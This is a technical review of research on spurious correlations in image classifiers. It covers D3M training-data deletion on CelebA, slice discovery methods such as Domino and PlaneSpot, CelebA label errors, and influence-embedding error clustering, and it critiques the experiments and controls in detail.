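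The method deletes every training image with a score below zero and trains a new classifier in the usual way on the rest. Zero is a natural threshold because the datamodel is a sum, so it predicts that deleting an image raises the weighted average margin if the image's score is negative and lowers it if the score is positive. A developer can also try several thresholds and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Jain and colleagues found that the zero threshold deletes slightly too many images. One possible reason is that D3M keeps using weights from the original classifier, even though the worst group should count for less as deletion reduces its loss.

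### Results against balancing and GroupDRO

The main test used CelebA-Age, a version of the age task with about 40,000 images in the majority groups (old men and young women) and 10,000 in the minority groups (old women and young men). For a ResNet-18 image network trained from scratch, deleting the images with negative scores raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%.

Jain and colleagues also tested CelebA-Blond, Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and compared D3M with five other remedies:

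- Subsampling balances the dataset by deleting random examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size.
- Balanced batches keep all the data, but draw each training batch so that every group is equally represented.
- GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, keeps adjusting the weights of the groups during training so that the model concentrates on those with the highest loss.
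- Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains another with extra copies of the examples that the first got wrong.
- Last-layer retraining keeps the features that an ordinary network has learned and fits a new final layer on validation data with equal numbers from each group.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
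|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Subsampling | training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Balanced batches | training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
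| GroupDRO | training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M loses to last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and to GroupDRO on CelebA-Blond and MultiNLI, and it ties with balanced batches on CelebA-Age. Jain and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds result to the unusual validation set, which has 133 images of waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Last-layer retraining fits the model directly to those extra images. An earlier workshop paper on the method was titled *Better than Balancing*, and D3M does beat subsampling on all four datasets and balanced batches on all but CelebA-Age.

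Many of these differences are small, and the table has no error bars. A lead of half a point means little, given how much accuracy on old women varied between runs in the 2022 age experiment. The appendix also gives D3M's MultiNLI result as 75.5%, not 76.0%.

The Waterbirds baselines are suspiciously weak. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 91.4% for GroupDRO, 86.7% for Just Train Twice and 74.9% for ordinary training. Part of the gap may come from the network, since many published Waterbirds results use the larger ResNet-50. On CelebA-Blond the two tables agree fairly well, so D3M's good result there is more convincing. On MultiNLI, the figures for GroupDRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining are identical in both tables, so Jain and colleagues probably took them from earlier papers, which may have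 used a different training set-up.

The ranking of the baselines also varies between datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that GroupDRO generally corrected models more than last-layer retraining did, the opposite of the Waterbirds result above. Those experiments used small training sets, mostly of 800 images. The gains on minority groups sometimes came with lower accuracy on majority groups.

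D3M has a similar drawback. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy* that the method maintains overall accuracy. For CelebA-Age, Jain and colleagues give balanced accuracy, the plain average of the four group accuracies, which rose from 78.0% to 81.1%, or about 12 points summed over the four groups. But the originally worst group gained at least 19 points, so the other three must have lost at least 6 or 7 points between them. Most of that loss was probably in the majority groups. These groups make up 80% of the faces in the training set, so overall accuracy could have fallen in a population with the same proportions.

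### Ten thousand images or thirty thousand

To find out how many deletions the improvement required, the researchers deleted CelebA-Age images in order of score, starting with the most negative, and retrained at each stage. They plotted worst-group accuracy against the number deleted, with confidence intervals from ten runs. The plot also has two control curves, one for deleting random images from the whole training set and one for deleting them from the majority groups only. The majority-only control requires the gender labels of the training images, which D3M does not use.

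D3M improved worst-group accuracy with far fewer deletions than either control. It needed about 10,000, while full balancing requires deleting 30,000 of the 40,000 majority images. Even if all of D3M's deletions came from the majority groups, those groups would still outnumber the minority groups by three to one. Yet its classifier did better on its worst group than one trained on equal numbers. The majority's size therefore can't fully explain the failure, and some majority images must do much more harm than others. Kimia Hamidieh, one of the lead researchers, told Zewe that other methods assume every data point matters equally, and that the results contradict this.

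Part of D3M's lead over subsampling comes from keeping more data, though. Balanced batches delete no images and reach 75.6% on CelebA-Age, compared with 68.5% for subsampling. Since both methods treat the groups equally, the seven-point difference is roughly the accuracy lost by deleting 30,000 images. The majority-only control is more informative than the comparison with full balancing because it can be compared with D3M at the same number of deletions.

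The paper's introduction gives a different ratio, with D3M removing "2.4× fewer" examples than balancing. Going from 30,000 to 10,000 deletions is a factor of three, while 2.4 would mean about 12,500 deletions. The most likely explanation is that 10,000 is roughly the best number of deletions on the curve and 12,500 is the number of images with negative scores. That would fit the finding that the zero threshold deletes slightly too many images, but Jain and colleagues don't explain the figure. Zewe's "about 20,000 fewer" is the difference between 30,000 and 10,000.

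### Deleting five named slices

CelebA has many annotations besides age and gender, such as hair colour, eyeglasses and facial hair, and Jain and colleagues used them to describe the images with low scores. They combined each age label with each annotation, which gave slices such as "young, wearing eyeglasses", and averaged the alignment scores of the training images in each slice. The five slices with the most negative averages were:

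- young people with grey hair
- old people with a five o'clock shadow
- old people with bushy eyebrows
- young people with blond hair
- old people with sideburns

They then deleted every training image in these five slices, whatever its own score, and retrained. Worst-group accuracy was 68.4%.

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA-Age |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| Without the five slices | 68.4% |
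| Without random majority images, until the groups are equal | 68.5% |
| Without every image that has a negative score | 75.6% |

The 11.7-point gain is far larger than the usual variation between training runs, so removing these slices reduced the failure. The slices are also plausible causes. Stubble and sideburns are mostly found on men, and 94% of the images labelled blond in CelebA-Blond show women. Four of the five slices therefore come largely from the majority groups.

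But named slices achieved only about 62% of the improvement that individually chosen images did, a gap of seven points. The June 2024 preprint described this as "performing competitively with D3M". The final version more fairly calls it only a viable strategy.

### Why whole slices did worse

Averaging hides the differences between images in a slice. If 300 images in a slice of 1,000 score −1.0 and the other 700 score +0.1, the average is −0.23, so the slice looks harmful. Deleting only the 300 harmful images would give a predicted gain of 300 units, but deleting the whole slice would give only 230, because the other 700 were helping slightly. Deleting slices also leaves harmful images outside the five slices in the training set. An image of an old man with no stubble, sideburns or bushy eyebrows may strengthen the link between age and gender as much as an image of one who has all three.

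Ranking slices by their average score also favours small slices with a few extreme scores, while a large slice with a mildly negative average can do more harm in total. The slices also overlap, since many men with sideburns have bushy eyebrows. Two slices may have low averages because of the same images, in which case deleting the second helps less than its average would imply. Even without overlap, an average doesn't account for the interactions between similar images that Heo and colleagues try to capture.

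Because of how the slices are defined, deleting them also creates new spurious correlations. Once no training image shows an old person with a five o'clock shadow, having one perfectly predicts youth in the training set. Bushy eyebrows and sideburns also become perfect predictors of youth, while blond hair and grey hair become perfect predictors of old age. Grey hair really is a sign of age, but the other four correlations are spurious.

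These new correlations might account for some of the gain. They push the classifier toward labeling men as young and women as old, the reverse of the original bias. This would help young men and old women, the two groups that previously had the lowest accuracy, but it would also create errors on old men with stubble and young women with blond hair. Jain and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy for this experiment, so the extent of the effect is unknown, and the worst group afterwards may not be the one that was worst before. Measuring accuracy on old men with and without stubble would be an easy check. Deleting individual images does less of this damage as long as some examples of each combination remain.

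Describing a slice may still be useful, since a developer could use the five descriptions to decide where to look and then delete only the low-scoring images in those slices. Jain and colleagues didn't test this combination, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from deleting useful images inside the slices and how much from leaving harmful images outside them.

### The missing control

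The deletion plot has suitable random controls for individually chosen images, but Jain and colleagues report no size-matched control for the five slices. They also don't report how many images each slice contains, so readers can't find the corresponding point on the majority-only curve.

Without such a control, better group balance could explain the whole gain. Subsampling improves the balance without using hair or eyebrow attributes, and it reaches almost the same accuracy, 68.5%. Removing the five slices is more efficient than removing random majority images if the slices contain far fewer than 30,000 images, but if they contain close to 30,000, selecting images by slice has almost no benefit over selecting them at random.

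A good control would delete the same number of randomly chosen images with the same mix of ages and genders. For every old man in the five slices, for example, it would delete a random old man from the whole training set. If accuracy then rose to about 68%, the improvement would come from the gender balance alone. A much smaller rise would be evidence that something about these particular faces matters. Deleting the slices one at a time would also help show which of the five were responsible.

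The experiment supports the claim that removing a coherent training slice reduces the failure, at least when the five slices are removed together. It doesn't establish that anyone could have predicted the size of the reduction. The alignment scores imply a prediction for the weighted margin, but Jain and colleagues don't compare it with the result of retraining, either for the slices or for the individual images.

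### Label errors in the slices

The researchers looked at random images from the most negative slices and found that many had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair that an annotator had marked as grey. The age classifier never sees hair annotations during training, so a young woman with platinum blond hair and the label "young" is still a correct training example. The mistake only affects the name of her slice. "Young people with grey hair" may consist largely of young blond women, which would make it much the same slice as "young people with blond hair".

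If an old, grey-haired person is labelled "young", the age label itself is wrong, and training on the image teaches the classifier the wrong answer. Such images would be concentrated in the slice of people labelled "young" who have grey hair, because few young people really have grey hair. Jain and colleagues don't count how many errors were of each kind.

CelebA's annotations contain many errors. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two people checked a sample of the labels by hand and agreed on corrections. They found that the label was wrong for 17.0% of 500 images marked as showing grey hair and 3.8% of 953 marked as not showing it. The error rate for grey-hair labels is probably higher among young people, since fewer of them have grey hair. For images marked as showing a beard, the estimated error rate was up to 40%. The paper also reports that two annotators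 working independently agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of 40 common attributes. Slices built from these annotations will include some images that don't belong and miss some that do, which is another reason why deleting whole slices might do worse than deleting chosen images.

Part of D3M's success may also come from removing images with wrong age labels. The factor $1-p_i$ in the TRAK formula gives large coefficients to training images that the classifier gets wrong, and these often include mislabelled images. Removing them could improve a classifier even if there were no spurious correlation. In that case, it would make sense to correct the labels and keep the images, which might work better than deletion for groups with few examples. A useful experiment would be to correct the age labels in the low-scoring slices, retrain, and compare the result with deletion.

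Qiao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their method trains a network on most of the training data, then retrains only the last layer on the remaining examples. It uses influence functions to adjust the weight of each remaining example so that the groups with the highest loss improve. When they deliberately mislabeled up to 40% of these examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, almost all the mislabeled minority images received a weight close to zero. Choosing examples by their estimated effect on the worst-performing groups can therefore also filter out mislabeled ones.

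### Later evidence

No one appears to have independently replicated the CelebA-Age result or the five-slice removal. Repeating the work should be fairly easy, because Jain and colleagues have released code that takes trained models and the validation groups and returns a list of training images to keep.

The reweighting experiments by Qiao and colleagues come closest to an independent test of the main idea. Their best models gave very different weights to examples from the same group, and the groups' total weights were unequal. This agrees with the finding that some majority images matter much more than others, and that equal group sizes aren't necessary. Their method reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA-Blond and 78.5% on MultiNLI, but average accuracy fell. They didn't compare it with D3M.

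Other research suggests the scores may be inaccurate. Andrew Ilyas, who worked on D3M, also worked on *MAGIC*, a 2025 method that computes exact gradients through the whole training process. TRAK was one of the baselines it was compared with. In a test on CIFAR-10, the researchers deleted a random 1% of the training images and predicted the loss on individual test images. Predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for *MAGIC* and 0.25 for existing methods.

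D3M doesn't need such precise predictions, because it uses only the sign of each score and averages over 100 models and many validation images, which should cancel out much of the noise. The *MAGIC* test concerned one model with a fixed seed. But D3M deletes about a fifth of the training set, and the deleted images are far from random, so a linear approximation that works for a random 1% may fail here.

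An exact version of D3M may now be feasible. The loss-weighted average margin is a single number, so one *MAGIC*-style gradient calculation would give the scores of all training images for one trained model. This would require training in which small changes to the data weights have smooth effects, which standard training doesn't always guarantee. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover such gradients for many test examples at once. That would be more useful for AUTO-D3M, a variant that infers the groups from the coefficients of individual validation images.

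Simpler methods have also become competitive. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) slightly alters each training image and checks whether a fully trained model's prediction changes. Predictions change far more often for images that go against the spurious correlation, because the model has fitted those images individually instead of using the shared rule. Using these changes to rebalance the training set raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels. D3M raised it from a similar 57.9% to 87.2%, but needed 100 trained models and group labels for the validation set. Kumar's method needs no group labels and only two passes through one model for each image.

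In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) object to selecting data by a single score per example. They show that common scores based on the training loss mostly reflect the spurious feature, so an ordinary bird can seem difficult merely because of its background. The objection applies only partly to D3M, because an alignment score measures an image's effect on chosen validation groups, not its difficulty. The score still depends partly on difficulty through the factor $1-p_i$.

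D3M also depends on well-chosen validation groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested resampling and GroupDRO with different groupings of the same data, including CelebA. Some groupings improved worst-group accuracy, while others made it worse than with no intervention. The study did not test D3M, but D3M's scores are averages over the groups it receives, so a poor choice of groups could lead it to delete the wrong images.

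## Finding failing slices in image embeddings, and what people make of them

The main version of D3M needs someone to name the groups a classifier handles badly. CelebA's annotations make this easy, but most image collections have no comparable annotations. A hospital testing a classifier that detects collapsed lungs may have X-rays and diagnoses, but no record of which patients already had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. Some classifiers have learned to rely on the drain and often miss collapsed lungs in patients without one, who may not have had treatment yet.

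Slice discovery methods use a trained classifier and a labelled test set to find sets of images that should have a high error rate and share something a person can name.

*The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method, called Spotlight. The last hidden layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and similar inputs tend to get similar lists. Spotlight moves a ball-shaped region through the space of these lists to find the highest average loss, subject to a minimum size. Regions holding about 0.1% of the data were too selective to show a common theme, and regions holding 10% were too inclusive, so the researchers used 2% for images and 5% for other data. In a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews, the first region held reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. The individual reviews with the highest loss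 were almost all mislabelled, so a developer who read only those would have missed the problem with Spanish.

### How Domino forms and names a slice

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, replaced the classifier's own representation with one that also covers language. Their method has three steps.

The first step is to embed every test image with a model such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. CLIP converts images and text into points in the same space and puts a photograph close to phrases that describe it.

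The second step is to fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping clusters. Each cluster, or candidate slice, has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. For image $i$ with embedding $z_i$, label $y_i$ and prediction $\hat y_i$, the fitting procedure maximises

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

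The exponent $\gamma$ controls the trade-off between coherence and error rate. At $\gamma=0$, the labels and predictions have no effect, and the model clusters images by appearance alone. As $\gamma$ grows, the model increasingly groups images with the same kind of error, even if they look less alike.

Suppose the classifier mistakes an old woman for a young one, and her photograph fits the appearance of slice A four times as well as that of slice B. The slices are equally large and 90% of the people in each are old, but the classifier predicts "young" for 10% of A and 90% of B. At $\gamma=0$, the photograph has an 80% probability of belonging to A. At $\gamma=1$, the weights are 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 for A and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for B, so the probability of A falls to 31%, and at $\gamma=2$ it falls to 5%. With a very large $\gamma$, each slice would contain one combination of label and prediction,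 such as "old, predicted young", and its images might have nothing else in common.

The third step is to name each slice. Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. The difference should represent what distinguishes these images from the rest of their class. Domino then compares this difference with thousands of phrases and returns the closest. None of the steps requires access to the classifier's internals, so the method also works on a model available only through an API.

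### Tests with planted faults

To measure how often the method works, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed classifiers with known faults. They built 1,235 test settings from CelebA, ImageNet, chest X-rays and brain recordings by changing the data in one of three ways. For the photographs, they also checked how often Domino's list of phrases contained the slice's name or a synonym:

| Planted fault | Strength | Name ranked first | Name in top ten |
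|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 1% to 10% of its class | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Spurious correlation between the label and another attribute | correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy labels in one subgroup | 1% to 30% of its labels wrong | 39.0% | 48.7% |

A trained network may also have faults that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of them would wrongly appear to have failed. The researchers therefore added simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slice were random.

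Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The main measure was precision at 10, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked images that belong to the planted slice. On rare and noisy slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model averaged 0.639, about twice the score of the next-best method.

The advantage of a joint image-text space is less clear. With simulated classifiers, CLIP embeddings beat those of BiT, a model trained on images alone, by 9 points. With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT embeddings did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own representation by nearly 15 points.

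Sorting images by their combination of true label and prediction, a much cruder method, beat Domino's mixture model on spurious correlations. The age classifier shows why. It misclassified 9.6% of old men and 45.8% of old women, so in a test set with equal numbers of each, women would make up 83% of the old faces it got wrong. Taking all of those errors would nearly recover the slice without any clustering.

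Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, object that such evaluations mostly use models with a single planted fault. They trained classifiers on artificial images of coloured shapes and planted one to three faults in each by mislabelling the training images in chosen groups. They also introduced PlaneSpot, which reduces the classifier's representation of each image to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the images. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

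PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted groups, Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. On photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, the figures fell to 48%, 14% and 38%, even though the researchers relaxed the criterion for success. Every method did worse as the number of faults rose, often because it merged two faults into one slice, from which a developer can't tell that two separate repairs may be necessary.

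### What people conclude from a slice

All these scores compare a slice with a group the researchers already know. In practice, someone has to look at the images and decide what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reach the right conclusion.

They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any faults, and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of misclassified images, making 60 slices in total. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, so that three students saw each slice. For each slice, a student looked at up to 20 images, wrote down a group on which the model seemed to fail,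 and marked which images belonged to it.

The researchers then checked each hypothesis on a wider sample. For "broccoli on pizza", they would search the test photographs for examples and measure how often the network detected the broccoli. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on the group was at least 20 percentage points below accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

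| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The standard errors, about 7 to 8 points, are too large to conclude much about PlaneSpot. A quarter of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were still wrong, and a company that acted on one of them might spend months collecting the kind of photographs its model already handles well.

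Coherence didn't help distinguish correct hypotheses from wrong ones. Students matched almost the same number of images in PlaneSpot's slices as in Domino's. Across the two methods, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. This casts doubt on the measure used in earlier studies, which counted a slice as a success if people could describe most of its images.

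The students also disagreed about what they were seeing. For 75% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, at least two of the three students wrote distinct hypotheses, and for 30% all three differed. Differing hypotheses could still be right, since a network can fail on two overlapping groups. But a slice has no single obvious meaning, so the choice of training data to blame may depend on who looked at the images.

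### Why a slice of errors overstates the failure

A coherent slice can mislead because the method chose its images partly because the model misclassified them. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% produces a coherent slice with zero accuracy, and a developer may conclude that the classifier always fails on such images.

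Less extreme selection has the same effect. Let $e$ be the error rate on the whole group, $s_1$ the chance that the method puts a misclassified member into the slice, and $s_0$ the same chance for a correctly classified member. By Bayes' theorem, the error rate in the slice is

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{slice})=\frac{e\,s_1}{e\,s_1+(1-e)\,s_0}.$$

If the method selects 80% of the misclassified zebras ($s_1$) and 10% of the others ($s_0$), then a group with an error rate of 10% produces a slice with an error rate of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. The slice's error rate matches the group's only if $s_1=s_0$, and a method designed to find errors makes $s_1$ larger. Johnson and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting images that fit the slice's description, without looking at the predictions, and measuring accuracy on those.

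### Choosing the attributes in advance

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, find failing slices without clustering. A safety expert first lists the attributes that matter, such as age, gender and headwear. CLIP then labels every test image with these attributes, and a search ranks combinations of up to two of them by error rate and slice size.

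In one test, a general-purpose image classifier was right on 94.4% of CelebA's 202,599 photographs, with any answer other than "person" counted as an error. Many of its errors were on people in hats, whom it often classified as an "artifact". Among combinations of CelebA's own annotations, women in hats had the highest error rate, at 69%.

With CLIP's labels, the same figure is 38%, because CLIP included many images that didn't belong in the group. Labelling errors can therefore hide a failure, while selecting images because the classifier got them wrong exaggerates it. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for bad labels by checking 60 images per attribute by hand, which raised the estimate to 61%. Their correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. It wouldn't work on Domino's slices, because the classifier's mistakes partly determine which images are in them.

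Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran Domino on this classifier. Its top slice held 11,726 images with an error rate of 62%, and contained 64% of the false negatives, the photographs in which the classifier missed the person. They consider such a slice too broad to act on. Their figures support this, since people with hats who aren't bald account for only about 38% of the errors, so Domino had probably combined hats with other problems. The slice overlapped little with any of the five worst combinations of attributes, and its description was generic. Spotlight's top slice was smaller and held 33% of the false negatives, but Spotlight doesn't provide descriptions.

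The comparison covers only each method's top slice, and it favours attributes on the experts' list. A clustering method might find a weakness that the experts didn't think to list, but finding it is of little use if nobody can recognise it.

### Concepts inside the classifier

In May 2026, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, took the descriptions from the classifier itself. Their method requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE works as follows:

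1. Take the misclassified validation images and find the concepts whose values most affect the predicted label.
2. Cluster these images by their scores on those concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
3. Describe each cluster by the concepts that would most change an image's membership if someone altered them.

The table compares it with Domino on models that learned concepts and labels jointly. Purity is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the known failing group.

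| Dataset | Precision at 10, Domino | Precision at 10, CB-SLICE | Purity, Domino | Purity, CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE leads in purity partly because it clusters only misclassified images, while Domino also has to place the correctly classified ones. Every CB-SLICE slice therefore has an accuracy of zero, whatever the accuracy of the group it represents. On Waterbirds, the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so "landbirds on water" would be a poor description of where it fails.

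In one slice of landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds, it had also wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, including almost all of those on lakes. In other slices, the model predicted every concept correctly but still chose the wrong label, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in the training data. For example, blond men without big noses made up about 1.5% of the data, while blond women without big noses made up about 22%.

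Konforti and colleagues leave repair to future work. They don't report retraining a model to test these explanations, so their counts establish only a statistical relation between the training data and the failure.

### From a failing slice to its training cause

Slice discovery can show that a model fails on a coherent test slice, if someone checks the slice's description on new images, but it doesn't identify the training data responsible. For example, an age classifier might fail on old women because its training data included very few of them, because annotators had labelled many of them "young", or because the data included so many old men that the classifier learned to rely on gender. A developer who looked only at test photographs might see much the same slice in all three cases.

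Each cause calls for a different repair. If old women are scarce, the developer should collect more photographs of them. If their labels are wrong, the developer should correct the labels, because having the same annotators label more photographs would add more errors. If old men outweigh them in the training data, deleting or down-weighting some of the men may help, but this wouldn't fix wrong labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted versions of all three causes, so they knew the true cause in each case. But they scored Domino on whether it found the slice, and its output doesn't include a cause.

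A failure may also have little to do with the training data. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) separate errors caused by the data from those caused by the difficulty of the task, such as when objects are hidden or tiny. They compared the worst tenth of slices across models and found an average overlap of 86% for four object detectors but 31% for three bear classifiers. They take the high overlap as a sign that detection is inherently hard. This is plausible, but the overlap could also come from gaps in the training data if the detectors were trained on similar photographs.

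Repair experiments don't identify the cause either. When Chen and colleagues added 500 training images chosen to match the failing slices, the bear classifier's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%, so nearly two-thirds of the gain came from having more data. The remaining 2.2 points suggest that the slices were useful for choosing new images, but they don't show which of the original training images caused the failures.

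Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, found that a detector missed bicycles partly hidden by people. They searched the existing training set for bicycles matching that description and gave them more weight in further training. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after the same kind of training without the weights. They don't report a control that gives extra weight to random bicycle images.

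They also repaired face classifiers using slices from earlier methods. Domino and a method called FACTS had both achieved a precision at 10 of 0.90 on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy after repair was 82.7% with Domino's slices and 60.0% with those from FACTS. Precision at 10 depends on only ten images per slice, while the repair used a score for every image, so methods with the same precision at 10 can lead to very different accuracy after repair.

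Searching the training set for images that match a failing test slice works best when those images are scarce or mislabelled. If a model fails on old women because the training set has too many old men, a search for "old women" won't find the cause. InfEmbed, a method from 2023, instead groups test errors by the training examples that influenced them.

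## Grouping errors by the training examples behind them

An age classifier that relies on gender misclassifies old women as young and young men as old. The photographs look different and have opposite labels, so a method that clusters images by appearance will treat these as two separate failures. But the same training images, the many old men and young women, cause both. A developer who could see which training examples drove each prediction would recognize the two failures as one problem.

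Two methods use this idea. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduced InfEmbed, which clusters test examples by the estimated influence of the training data on them. AUTO-D3M, the variant of D3M that needs no group labels, uses similar estimates to split each class in two, then deletes training images and retrains the model.

### What InfEmbed clusters

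Wang and colleagues call a slice coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason". In their example, a hip-fracture detector used at a new hospital might fail on some X-rays because of a scanner pattern and on others because the patients are unlike any in its training data. A good method should put these two kinds of error in separate slices.

They define the reason for a prediction as its influence explanation, a list of the estimated influence of every training example on the test example $z$:

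$$E(z)=\big(I(z_1,z),\dots,I(z_N,z)\big),\qquad I(z_i,z)=\nabla\ell_i^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

Each entry is the usual influence-function estimate without the factor $1/N$. If the entry is positive, removing the training example should raise the loss on $z$, so the example helps. If it is negative, the example does harm.

A list with one entry per training example is too long to cluster directly. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate the inverse of $H$ using only the 100 directions in parameter space in which the loss curves most. If $M$ holds these directions as columns and $\Lambda$ holds the curvatures, then $H^{-1}\approx M\Lambda^{-1}M^{\top}$, and each example gets an influence embedding of 100 numbers:

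$$\mu(z)=\Lambda^{-1/2}M^{\top}\nabla\ell(z).$$

The dot product of two embeddings, $\mu(z_i)^{\top}\mu(z)$, equals the approximated influence of one example on the other. Test examples with similar embeddings must also have similar influence explanations, because

$$\lVert E(a)-E(b)\rVert^2\le C\,\lVert\mu(a)-\mu(b)\rVert^2,$$

where $C$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the training embeddings. This guarantee covers only the approximated influences. The inverse of $H$ is largest in the directions with the least curvature, and these are the directions that the approximation drops.

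InfEmbed then runs k-means on the test embeddings. K-means assigns each example to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats. Few developers know how many slices to ask for, so a second version, InfEmbed-Rule, keeps splitting the data into three until it finds slices below a chosen accuracy and above a chosen size.

A simple case shows what makes two embeddings similar. If only the last layer counts and the curvature is the same in every direction, the dot product for two examples is

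$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;x^{\top}x'.$$

Here $x$ is the last-layer representation, $y$ is a list with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities. Two examples therefore tend to share a slice if they have similar representations and the network makes the same mistake on both. InfEmbed's formula determines the balance between these two factors, whereas Domino sets it with an exponent $\gamma$ that the user has to tune.

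### Finding an opponent in two dimensions

For a failing slice, Wang and colleagues look for slice opponents, the training examples estimated to raise the slice's loss the most. They sum the embeddings of the slice's members to get a vector $v$, compute $v^{\top}\mu(z_i)$ for every training example $z_i$, and select the examples with the most negative values.

Suppose the last layer of an age classifier represents each face with two numbers. The first is 2 for a man and −2 for a woman, and the second is 1 if the face looks old and −1 if it looks young. The classifier relies mostly on the first number, and its probability of "old" is 0.9 for old men, 0.8 for young men, 0.2 for old women and 0.1 for young women. If curvature is equal in every direction, a face's embedding is its two numbers, each multiplied by (label − probability), where the label is 1 for old and 0 for young. This omits a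 minus sign that cancels in the dot product of two embeddings.

Take a slice of ten misclassified old women. Each has the embedding 0.8 × (−2, 1) = (−1.6, 0.8), so $v$ = (−16, 8). The dot products with five training images are:

| Training image | Label | Label minus probability | Embedding | Dot product with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old woman | old | 0.8 | (−1.6, 0.8) | 32 |
| Young man | young | −0.8 | (−1.6, 0.8) | 32 |
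| Old man | old | 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1) | −2.4 |
| Young woman | young | −0.1 | (0.2, 0.1) | −2.4 |
| Old woman, wrongly labelled | young | −0.2 | (0.4, −0.2) | −8 |

The old man and the young woman are opponents even though both have correct labels, and they share an embedding because both teach the classifier to infer age from gender. The same arithmetic applies to test errors. A misclassified young man has the embedding (−1.6, 0.8), exactly like a misclassified old woman, so k-means would put them in one slice. (In many image networks the last-layer numbers are never negative, which makes slices with mixed labels less likely.)

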